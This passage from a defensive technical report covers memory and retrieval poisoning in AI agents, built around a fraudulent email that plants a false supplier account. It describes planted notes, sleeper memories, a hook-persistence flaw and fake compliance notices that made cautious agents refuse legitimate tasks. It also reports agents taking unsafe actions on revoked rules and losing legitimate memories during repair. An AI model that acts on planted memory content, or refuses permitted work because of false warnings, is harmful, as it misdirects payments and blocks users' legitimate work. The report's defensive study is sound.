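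The extra questions came from consolidation, in which the system merged entries on the same topic every five sessions. In the labels condition, a merged entry took the lowest trust and the earliest expiry date of its parts. Suppose the assistant has an untrusted note of a supplier's account, asks the user about it and stores the answer as trusted. Merging the two entries makes the answer untrusted, so the assistant asks again when the supplier next sends an invoice. For the three careful models, between 42% and 52% of exchanges with the user were about information the user had already supplied.

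The same merging did more damage during an attack, because a planted note could make the user's own instruction expire. Sonnet lacked the detail it needed for 12% of requests with labels alone and 2% with enforcement, which kept trusted and untrusted entries from being merged. An operator who adds labels to an existing memory system should block such merges at the same time.

These results probably somewhat overstate how well the defence would work in practice. The planted texts were fixed templates that didn't adapt to the defence, the office tasks were synthetic, and the simulated user always knew the right answer and gave it immediately. On the other hand, marking everything from a session as untrusted probably caused more questions than finer labelling would. An attacker's wording of an entry doesn't affect whether enforcement succeeds, but a real person has to pay attention to the prompt.

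### Reviewers who stop reading

The best field evidence on whether people pay attention to warnings comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. For warnings about a site's security certificate, they clicked through 70.2% in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. Warnings can work, but their design and frequency matter.

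People also clicked through the most common certificate errors fastest, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of fatigue. Chrome users opened the detailed explanation for only 1.6% of certificate warnings, so an approval prompt shouldn't put important evidence behind a link.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 people who installed phone apps over three weeks and saw about five permission warnings per weekday. At the start, participants rejected 87% of apps that asked for risky permissions. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% for people who always saw the same design and 76% for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. No risky app harmed anyone, so some participants may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were false alarms.

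*The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments in which people who had learned to dismiss routine notifications carried the habit over to security warnings that resembled them. A prompt about a changed bank account should therefore look or work differently from the assistant's everyday messages.

AI agents can produce far more prompts than browsers do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. But when a controlled study replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

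Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published the study to support making that reviewer the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than employees would, because they weren't working on their own projects. The decline during a session is more convincing because it resembles the one Vance and colleagues found over three weeks.

An automated reviewer probably wouldn't solve the account B problem. The reviewer Anthropic describes receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the documents the agent has read. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice and the assistant pays account B, the action appears to match the request. This reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went too far, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

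Letting people write their own rules may not help much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action as it came up blocked 60% of these, while people who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40%.

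The rules were weak because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since people may have welcomed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and no real money was at stake. But a company that already knows what it wants should decide in advance, for example with a rule that the assistant never pays an account until someone has independently confirmed it.

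*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends saving people's attention for decisions that need it and asking a second person to review the most serious ones. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. It warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it doesn't show how well these measures work together for AI agents.

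### False warnings that block legitimate work

Making the assistant more cautious gives an attacker another way to disrupt its work. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, added a fake urgent compliance notice to material that agents read during legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of 51 tasks that an agent completed without the notice but failed with it.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to put caution first |
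|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini completed 96% of the tasks that had no fake notice under both sets of instructions. An operator who tested the cautious version only on ordinary work would see no problem.

Xiao then gave the agents accurate source labels and told them to check any warning against official records or the underlying content. The agents completed between 73% and 100% of 15 document tasks this way, compared with between 13% and 33% under the cautious instructions. The method helped less with publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. It also relies on the official record, and when the attacker could change that too, the agents almost always stopped.

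In the payments case, someone could disrupt payments without getting another account accepted, simply by emailing the company to say that account A is under investigation and all payments must stop. This email should trigger a check with the supplier, but it shouldn't freeze payments until further notice. Repeated false alarms could also make staff careless about the next real warning.

Defences that learn from attacks can make this kind of disruption last. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that writes new security rules after each incident. A single successful injection could make it write a rule so broad that it refused legitimate requests from authorised users. The original protection kept working, so a test that counted only blocked attacks would miss the damage. Testing each new rule on legitimate examples before adopting it reduced the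 wrongful refusals but didn't eliminate them.

### What the prompt should show

Many approval prompts give people little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts; some involved both.

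Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to improve the prompts. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs and asked them to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
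| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, because each had only 20 participants. Even the best design let through about a quarter of unsafe requests, in a test where every second request was unsafe. Staff who rarely encounter fraud would probably be less alert.

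For account B, the prompt could contain the following:

| Item | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay £40,000 for the supplier's April invoice |
| Old value | Account A, confirmed by a company user; the supplier last acknowledged a payment in February |
| New value | Account B, which the company has never paid |
| Source | One external email from an address the company had not dealt with before |
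| Age | The email arrived 34 days ago, and nobody has checked the change since |
| Consequence | The company may not be able to recover the money if B is wrong |
| Independent check | Call the supplier on the number that was on file before the email arrived |

Software, not the model, should fill in these lines from the provenance record. As in Louck's design, each approval should cover a single payment, and the gate should require a new approval if the assistant changes the account, amount or invoice.

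An "Approve" button would still let a tired clerk skip the call. Mitchell and colleagues describe designs in which people record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. Here, the clerk could type in the account number the supplier reads out over the phone, and the software could compare it with B. The prompt should mask some of B's digits so the clerk can't copy them from the screen.

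If the supplier reads out B, the system stores B as confirmed, and later invoices of a normal size need no prompt. If the supplier reads out A, the clerk pays A and reports the email as suspected fraud. If the number matches neither account, or nobody answers the phone, the payment should wait, because a late fee will almost certainly cost less than losing £40,000.

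## Reviewing the store and tracing a wrong decision to its source

A gate deals with a bad entry only when an action depends on it. The operator can also look for bad entries earlier, by reviewing the store on a schedule, and has to look for them afterwards if a payment to account B went to a thief. In a routine review, staff have limited time and no known fault to start from, so they mainly have to choose which entries to check. An investigation starts from a known wrong decision and depends on what the system logged at the time.

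### Which entries to check first

Four features make an entry worth checking early, and software can find all of them from the provenance records and the retrieval log.

| Entries | How to find them | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can drive a payment or a permission | Search for account numbers, recipients, roles and spending limits | Does the value match a record that someone else maintains? |
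| Retrieved often | Count retrievals, and include every file the agent loads automatically | Is the claim still true? |
| Rest on one outside source | Search for external labels without independent support | Has anyone confirmed the claim another way? |
| Changed recently | Compare the store with the last reviewed version | Who or what made the change, and did a label rise? |

Reviewers should start with entries that have several of these features. The note about account B has three of them on the day the assistant saves it.

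Retrieval counts show how much harm a wrong entry could do, but they are a poor guide to which entries are wrong. A system rarely retrieves a sleeper memory before a related request, so it might retrieve a planted note about an annual insurance payment only once a year.

The review should also cover files that few people think of as memory. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that researchers at Cisco found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A developer copied a software project and agreed when the agent suggested installing the project's missing packages. Malicious content then spread from the project into the agent's memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically, and stayed there across other projects and reboots. Cleaning only the project would have left the copies in memory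 and in the hooks. Anthropic has since closed the route that Cisco reported.

Another way to choose entries for review is to list the questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm, search the store for each one and check the entries that come back. An attacker needs a false entry to be retrieved for these questions, so it will usually be near the top of the results. With one question for each of 40 suppliers and five entries retrieved per question, the operator checks at most 200 entries. Reading the five entries together may also expose an attack like EvoBreak, in which each record looks harmless alone. This method won't find entries that are retrieved only when a query contains a trigger phrase the operator doesn't know.

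### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share p of the entries is bad and a reviewer draws n entries at random from a large store. The chance that all n are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad entry, the reviewer needs

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Drawing a bad entry doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't recognise it as bad. If the reviewer recognises a share s of the bad entries drawn, s · p replaces p in the formula.

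| Share of bad entries | Recognises all of them | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 249 | 498 | 2,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The 1.2% is the share that Karunanidhi planted in *Utility Under Attack*. The one-in-ten figure matches a result for CorruptRAG, where a language model used as a detector recognised only 10% of the attack's texts. Checking entries against another record takes longer per entry than just reading them, but it could greatly reduce the number of entries that need to be checked.

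If a reviewer who would recognise any bad entry finds none in a random sample of 249, the operator can be 95% confident that less than about 1.2% of the store is bad. Random samples are even better at finding a faulty process. If a summariser drops the doubt from a tenth of its notes, a random sample of 29 of those notes has a 95% chance of including an example.

Random samples are nearly useless for finding a single targeted entry. If one of 10,000 entries contains a false account number, a sample of 249 has a 2.5% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the sample would need 9,500 entries. Drawing a fresh sample of 249 every month raises the chance to about 26% over a year, but the invoice would be paid long before then. PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question among 2.7 million passages. A reviewer would have to read about 1.2 million randomly chosen passages to have a 95% chance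 of finding at least one of the five for a given question.

I would therefore spend most of the review time on the high-risk groups and the rest on a small random sample, to estimate how often ordinary entries are wrong.

### What to log for each decision

Suppose a supplier complains in June that nobody paid its April invoice, and the company discovers that the assistant sent the money to account B. By then, consolidation may have merged some notes in the store and others may have expired, so the investigator needs a record of what the model received in April.

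| Log | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The user's request and any search queries the agent wrote | To repeat the search |
| The retrieved entries, with version numbers | To read them as they were at the time |
| Each entry's rank, score and labels | To see why the system chose it and whether a label was wrong |
| The exact text placed in the model's input | To repeat the decision |
| The model version and its standing instructions | To avoid testing a different system |
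| The proposed action and its result | To establish what actually happened |
| The approver, and what the approval screen showed | To find out whether the person had the facts |

A system may retrieve ten passages but have room for only six, so Cui and Liu log both the retrieved entries and the exact input, including the position of each passage in it.

According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an event to the customer's audit log when a memory changes, and security staff can build alerts on these events. Microsoft's stated goal is to trace a memory from its source content to its influence on later conversations. The audit event Microsoft describes as available covers only the change to the memory, but an investigator also needs to know when the assistant used the memory.

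Logging can conflict with keeping the store clean. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* describes a health-tracking assistant that saves the names of the tools it used but not the data they returned. This keeps hostile tool output out of later conversations, but it also means nobody can check which data an answer relied on. A separate log that the agent can't read would avoid the conflict.

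The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log either, or an attacker who controls the agent could erase the evidence. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed. In the wider literature, MemLineage is one of the few systems with a tamper-evident log. A full log duplicates confidential emails and contracts, so it also needs its own access rules and a deletion date.

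### RAGForensics, step by step

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics that looks for the passages behind a wrong answer. It works like this:

1. **Retrieve:** A user reports a question and the wrong answer. The system repeats the search and retrieves the top k passages, five in the tests.
2. **Judge:** A language model receives the question, the wrong answer and one passage at a time. It decides whether the passage pushes towards that answer, and its instructions tell it to ignore whether the answer is true.
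3. **Remove:** The system sets aside every passage that the model flags.
4. **Repeat:** It searches again without those passages, which brings up the next-best matches. It stops when it has found k passages that the model considers harmless.

The repetition is necessary because an attacker can plant more texts than the system retrieves at once. The results hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of planted texts per question from five to 40.

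The RAGForensics tests covered three attacks on three datasets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. GPT-4o-mini both gave the answers and judged the passages. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the harmless ones. With about five harmless passages per question, the highest rate means roughly seven wrong flags in 50 investigations.

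The researchers also tried to fool the judge by adding a sentence claiming that the passage supported the correct answer, or by inserting the correct answer itself. Accuracy stayed at 96% or above.

RAGForensics identifies passages that support the reported answer, whether or not they are malicious. In these tests, planted texts caused every wrong answer, so the distinction rarely mattered. But suppose the assistant pays account A after the supplier has closed it. The judge would probably flag every old invoice that lists A, although all of them are genuine and were correct when written. The investigator should therefore check a flagged passage's provenance record before anyone deletes it.

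An attacker could also falsely report a correct payment to account A as an error, so that the system flags the evidence for A. Cui and Liu exclude dishonest reports from their threat model, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't test them. The operator should therefore confirm that an answer was wrong before starting a trace. RAGForensics needs a specific wrong answer to trace, so it doesn't work on attacks meant only to produce random errors.

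### Why a retrieved passage may not be the cause

The log shows which passages the model received, but the model may have ignored some of them or drawn the answer from its training. A citation is somewhat better evidence, but the model writes it as part of the answer and can cite a passage that agrees with the answer without having relied on it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had the model explain which passages it used. An investigator who went by those explanations would have missed 17% to 33% of the texts planted in the PoisonedRAG attack.

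To test whether a passage mattered, the investigator can run the same request with and without it. For a passage d, the effect is

effect(d) = P(wrong answer | all passages) − P(wrong answer | all passages except d)

Models can give different answers to the same input, so each version needs several runs. The payment tool has to be disconnected first. For the payment to account B, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

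| What the assistant receives | Runs that choose account B |
|---|---|
| Everything in the log | 9 of 10 |
| Everything except the invoice | 9 of 10 |
| Everything except the note from the email | 9 of 10 |
| Everything except a later summary of that note | 8 of 10 |
| Everything except the note and the summary | 0 of 10 |

If the investigator removed one entry at a time, all three would look almost irrelevant, because either the note or its summary is enough to produce the payment. The investigator therefore has to remove related entries together, using the lineage in the provenance record to identify them.

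One way to run the test is to blank out a passage in the logged input, which shows whether it affected that decision. The other is to delete the passage from the store and search again, which shows what the system would do from now on. But the new search may bring in a different passage, and if the answer then changes, it is hard to tell whether the deleted passage or the new one made the difference. I would start with the logged input to explain a past payment.

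Zhang, Liu and colleagues also use a rerun to recognise errors that no attack caused. If the wrong answer persists after RAGForensics has removed everything it flagged, they conclude that the model itself was at fault. This isn't fully reliable. In their tests on HotpotQA, the attacker's answer persisted in 6% to 12% of cases, all of them attacks. An honest but outdated document that the judge failed to flag could also cause a persistent error.

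Passing the removal test doesn't show that a passage was a good reason for the decision, so an investigator has to establish separately that the email caused the payment and that the email was false.

### Finding the sentence responsible

Sometimes the false text is a single sentence in an otherwise genuine document, such as a changed account number in a long contract. RAGForensics would flag the whole passage. Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, uses removal tests to narrow the search to a few words.

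The system starts with the log of a wrong answer and looks for that answer in the passages the model received. It masks those words in the highest-ranked passage that contains them and runs the model again. If the wrong answer disappears, the round ends. Otherwise, the system masks up to five passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most. Within that passage it tests up to five sentences, then up to 12 shorter pieces of text, and keeps halving the best candidate. If the wrong answer still appears, the system leaves those words masked and starts another round, up to a maximum of three.

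Cui and Liu measured how closely the marked text matched the planted text:

overlap = characters in both / characters in either

Averaged over six models, the overlap between the text RAGCharacter marked and the planted text ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 on Natural Questions and from 0.67 to 0.94 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack, where 1 is a perfect match. A version of RAGForensics that also had to quote the responsible words scored between 0.19 and 0.70 across the two datasets, but that comparison covered only the four open models. In RAGCharacter's worst result, 23% of the characters it marked were outside the planted text.

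These scores cover only answers that matched one of the planted claims. For five of the models, the researchers couldn't trace 25% to 48% of responses on MS-MARCO to any planted claim, and some of those responses may have been correct. The remaining model, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer in at least 88% of cases on both datasets. The method begins by searching for the wrong answer's exact words, so it probably works less well when the false claim is paraphrased or spread over several documents.

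RAGForensics and RAGCharacter were both tested on question answering over a retrieval store. In an agent's memory, however, the responsible note may be a summary of a summary, so after finding it, the investigator also has to follow its parent entries back to the original email. The operator can then start withdrawing everything that came from that email.

### What rules and guidance require

Most of the published guidance is voluntary, and it names retrieval stores and agent memory more directly than the law does.

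OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of security risks, gave the problem its own entry, ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning), in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). In the guidelines Velida quotes, OWASP names both memory and shared vector stores, the databases behind most retrieval stores. It advises operators to "require source attribution and detect suspicious updates or frequencies", keep snapshots for rollback, and have people review high-risk actions. OWASP's separate 2026 list for language-model applications includes a category for "vector and embedding weaknesses", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

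MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a non-binding catalogue of attacks on AI systems and possible countermeasures. The ATLAS entry *RAG Poisoning* covers malicious content in data that a retrieval system indexes, including plain false information. The entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions or preferences that an attacker gets an agent to add to its memory.

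NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. Its 2024 profile for generative AI recommends verifying that the data used for retrieval-augmented generation is grounded. The profile has no separate action for agent memory, so the framework covers memory only through its general advice on data provenance, security and monitoring.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its relevant articles apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. None of them mentions retrieval stores or agent memory.

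| Article | What it requires | How it bears on a store |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logging of events throughout the system's lifetime | Implied: for most systems, it doesn't list retrieved entries or any other specific fields |
| 14 | People who can understand, override and stop the system, and who know the risk of relying on it too much | Implied: a reviewer can hardly judge an output without seeing its source |
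| 15 | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Implied: planted text is a way to attack the system |

In Article 15, "data poisoning" refers to attacks on training data. A false document in a store fits better under the article's wording "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that only pays supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk, so its operator would have to decide what to log without a specific rule from the Act. Logs from high-risk systems must be kept for at least six months. That would cover an April payment that a supplier queries in June, but not a false entry saved a year before anyone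 used it.

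## Withdrawing false information and repairing what it touched

Suppose an investigation has shown that the supplier's email was fraudulent and caused the £40,000 payment to account B. The false account number is still in the assistant's memory, and another invoice falls due in July. Deleting the note the assistant made from the email may not be enough, because later summaries may also contain the number.

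### Six steps on a small graph

In this example, the assistant saved a note from the email. It later merged the note with something the user had said, and the resulting summary led to the payment:

(email → note) + user's statement → summary → payment

The user had said to pay this supplier within 14 days, to account A. The summary kept the 14 days but replaced A with B. The repair goes in this order:

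1. Contain the damage. Hold every payment to account B, stop the assistant from retrieving the note, and pause consolidation so that the number doesn't spread to new summaries. Copy the store and the logs before changing anything. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining bad entries and recording their lineage before deleting them, because deletion can destroy the evidence.
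2. Identify the source. The note's provenance record leads back to the email. Move the email out of the folders the assistant reads, or it may save the same claim again, and look for other messages from the same sender.
3. Find the derived entries. Follow the links forward from the email to the note, the summary and the payment. Then search for the account number itself, in case a link is missing.
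4. Remove or correct each entry.
5. Recheck past decisions. List every decision whose logged input contained the note or anything derived from it. Besides the payment, this might include a message that gave a colleague the wrong account number.
6. Confirm that the falsehood doesn't return. Repeat the request that went wrong, let consolidation run, and repeat the request again.

The right correction in step 4 depends on the kind of entry. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a memory system that revokes false beliefs, takes affected summaries out of use until it can rebuild them, and either compensates for an action or records it as irreversible. Applied to the payments case, this gives:

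| Item | Content | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The supplier has moved to account B | Keep as evidence, where the assistant can't read it |
| Note | The supplier uses account B | Revoke |
| User's statement | Pay within 14 days, to account A | Keep |
| Summary | Pay within 14 days, to account B | Quarantine, then rebuild from the user's statement |
| Payment | £40,000 to account B | Ask the bank to recall it, and record the loss if that fails |
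| Record of the payment | The last payment went to account B | Keep as history, but don't let it support another payment |

MemTX only logs the obligation to compensate for a wrong action, so someone still has to carry it out, for example by calling the bank. Li and colleagues, who built MemTX, tested nine memory systems on 24 simulated refund tasks, and theirs was the only one that caused no wrong refunds with any of five models. MemTX also checks entries before the agent acts on them, so the result can't be attributed to repair alone.

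### Withdrawing a conclusion when its reasons go

This way of following an error to its consequences is much older than language models. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, had a program record the justifications for its beliefs, so that it could update them when someone retracted an assumption. Recent papers on agent memory usually credit the account he published in 1979. In simplified form, the rule is:

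a conclusion stands if at least one of its recorded reasons has all its premises standing

The summary has only one reason, which combines the note and the user's statement. When the note is withdrawn, the summary is withdrawn too, even though the user's statement remains. If the supplier had separately confirmed account B by phone, the note would have had a second reason and would have remained after the email was withdrawn.

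A claim that loses its reasons may still be true, but the system no longer has recorded grounds for it. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance".

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to agent memory by giving each entry one of four states. When new information replaces an entry, the old entry is marked as superseded. A claim that rested on it is marked as needing verification, a decision that used the claim is kept only as history, and everything else stays active. The system deletes nothing, so an auditor can still check which account was on file in April. On 300 test questions, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when changes no longer spread to dependent entries, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the links between entries, so the test doesn't show whether a system could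 find them itself.

Those links can make a large difference. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, agents decided whether to publish items such as software libraries, and when a component failed, they were told only which one. An agent whose memory held separate facts published 62% of the items that depended on a failed component. When its memory recorded the dependencies, it published 0.3%. Discarding every earlier approval after any failure was just as safe but required 32% more checks. However, when users mentioned the dependencies in a different session from the approvals, the system missed some links and the agent published 9% to 22% of the affected items.

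MemTX has the same weakness. Li and colleagues checked more than 5.5 million states of a reduced version and found none in which a recorded descendant escaped repair, but the system can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded. In one group of tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it, and all nine systems failed every case. Even GPT-5.5, a strong model, didn't record where the copied content came from.

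*TRACE* (2026) describes a way to look for missing links. Software proposes many entries that a change might affect, and a verifier checks each one against the original observations. Sharing a topic with the change isn't enough to invalidate an entry. For example, a later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a change of destination can. In the payments case, a search for the supplier's name would also bring up its delivery address, which doesn't depend on the email and should stay.

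### Four ways to clean the store

An operator can delete the false entry, restore the whole store from a snapshot, remove entries by lineage, or quarantine them until a person reviews them.

| Method | Result in the payments case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The note disappears, but the summary still names account B | Leaves derived entries behind and may destroy evidence |
| Snapshot | The store returns to its state before the email | Loses every legitimate entry since then |
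| Lineage | The note goes, and the system rebuilds the summary from the user's statement | Misses entries whose links nobody recorded |
| Quarantine | The assistant can't use the note or the summary until someone has checked them | Takes staff time and holds back useful information |

Deleting a false entry is enough only if nothing else has used it. The journal article that cited the bixonimania preprints, for instance, needed its own retraction.

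Restoring a snapshot removes derived entries even if no one recorded the links, but the operator has to know when the false entry arrived. It can also discard a lot of good information. If the assistant saves 20 legitimate notes a day (an invented figure) and the company discovers the fraud 90 days after the email, a full restore discards 1,800 of them. The operator could add them back after checking which ones came from the email. Even without a full restore, the operator can use an old snapshot to recover legitimate text that a false entry replaced.

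Removal by lineage depends on correctly identifying the bad entries first. *Selective Revocation and Replay* describes a way to remove the influence of bad entries without wiping the rest, but the method starts only after someone has identified the suspicious ones.

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven recovery procedures on PurgeBench, a benchmark that plants 30 false or harmful entries of five kinds in a store. The score is

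score = [2EU / (E + U)] · R

where E measures how much of the planted content the procedure removed, U how much useful memory it kept, and R how well the store resisted the planted content's return. All three run from 0 to 1. Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because U is. A procedure with E at 0.8 and U at 0.9 would score 0.85 if nothing came back.

Removing every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. This is less precise than removal by lineage, since deleting all external email would remove genuine suppliers' details along with account B. It also works only if the record of each entry's source survives, as Motwani also found. A set of content detectors scored 0.036 because, like Aegis's screening, they missed plausible false statements. Munirathinam also names rollback as an effective method but gives no separate score. He built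 both the recovery tool and the benchmark, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

Removing entries by source failed when a trusted source's otherwise legitimate entry contained a false instruction, as did every other procedure that preserved useful memory. Suppose a clerk's entry correctly says that a supplier invoices monthly and allows 14 days for payment, but falsely says that it must always be paid at account B. Keeping the entry leaves the false instruction in place, while deleting it also loses the payment terms.

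The memorywire tool quarantines such entries for a person to review. It finds them by looking for text that reads like an instruction, so it might miss a plain statement that the account is B. The tool can preview its changes, and by default the operator can restore what it removes. Munirathinam suggests removing only the false words in future, but hasn't tested this. Storing each claim as a separate entry avoids part of the problem, because a reviewer can revoke the account number and keep the payment terms.

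### What agents lose when they repair their own memory

*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could remove false content without losing anything they needed. Its 310 cases come from 48 settings in office work, daily life, and code and science. In the paper's example, a PDF gives a payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the end date and in July pays an obsolete account.

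The researchers ran the cases on 24 configurations, which combined two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5). Each case began with an ordinary task that exposed the agent to the false content. If the agent saved the content, the researchers made two copies of its memory. They used one copy for a later task that the false content could affect, and the other for a repair request.

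The false content persisted in 84.2% of cases. In 50.3% of all cases, it persisted and then caused the intended harm. In 86.3% of the successfully poisoned cases, the agent removed or neutralised the false content when asked to repair its memory. But only 56.1% of these cases counted as selective repair, which also requires the agent to keep every legitimate memory on the case's list. The reported rates imply this breakdown of the poisoned cases:

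| | Kept every required memory | Lost at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the false content | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Left the false content | 6.4% | 7.3% |

An operator who checked only whether the false information was gone would miss the damage in 30.2% of cases. The payments assistant, for example, could lose both account B and the requirement to pay the supplier within 14 days.

Chen, Xie and colleagues didn't isolate the causes of these losses, but the test design suggests some possible ones. The repair request was the same in every case and didn't say which content was false, so the agent had to work that out. An agent that isn't sure what is wrong can remove the falsehood by deleting broadly. Some losses probably also came from deleting whole entries that mixed true and false statements. The standard was also strict, because losing a single required memory counted as a failure.

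The software around the model had a large effect on selective repair. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, selective repair succeeded in 93% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw but only 24% on Hermes. Better repair didn't always mean much better resistance to attack. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw, switching from the built-in memory to A-MEM raised selective repair from 46% to 88% but lowered the attack's overall success rate only from 59% to 56%.

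The researchers ran each case once per configuration, and a language model judged most of the results. The model agreed with two human reviewers about 91% of the time, so small differences between configurations may not be meaningful. An operator who identifies the false entry and lists what must stay would probably get better results than these agents did. Software can also compare the store before and after a repair and show a reviewer every entry that disappeared or changed.

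### Revoked entries that the search still returns

Many memory systems revoke an entry by marking it as invalid and keeping it for the record. This protects the agent only if the search takes the mark into account. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether it does in the memory systems Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee.

The researchers used nine scenarios, each with a revoked rule and its replacement. In one, the old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and the new rule forbade it. An agent then received an ordinary question, retrieved information from the store and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The researchers tested nine models, running each scenario ten times per model.

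Graphiti with its default settings and Mem0 with its default filter switched off returned the revoked rule every time and ranked it first. The Mem0 result therefore doesn't describe Mem0 as shipped. Across these two configurations, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
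|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the action the agent chose | 18.1% |
| Filter that keeps revoked entries out of the results | 0% |

The instruction achieved little because the agent received only the text of the two rules, without dates or status, and couldn't tell which was current. The revoked rules also tended to have more absolute wording, which Shen and colleagues think helped them rank first. The researchers gave the check on actions the text of the revoked rules, an advantage a deployed system wouldn't have.

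Across the five systems, revocation failed in three ways:

- **The system never recorded it.** When the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text, cognee, LangMem and Mem0 stored both rules and didn't mark the old one in any of the nine scenarios.
- **The system recorded it but hid the mark.** Zep marked the old rule in six of nine scenarios but left the mark out of its search results, so an application had nothing to filter on.
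- **The system showed the mark but didn't act on it.** This happened with Graphiti, and with Mem0 when its filter was off.

The 43.1% comes only from configurations where the mark was present and visible. An operator can find out which failure applies by revoking a harmless test entry, searching for it, and checking the results and the mark. The test should include a change described in ordinary text, since that is how most corrections reach an assistant.

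Shen and colleagues also built a guard between the agent and the memory system that withholds any entry marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of entries that make incompatible claims about the same subject and withholds the older one. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version used the order of the search results to decide which entry to withhold. In one set-up, this raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100% because the guard withheld the current rule.

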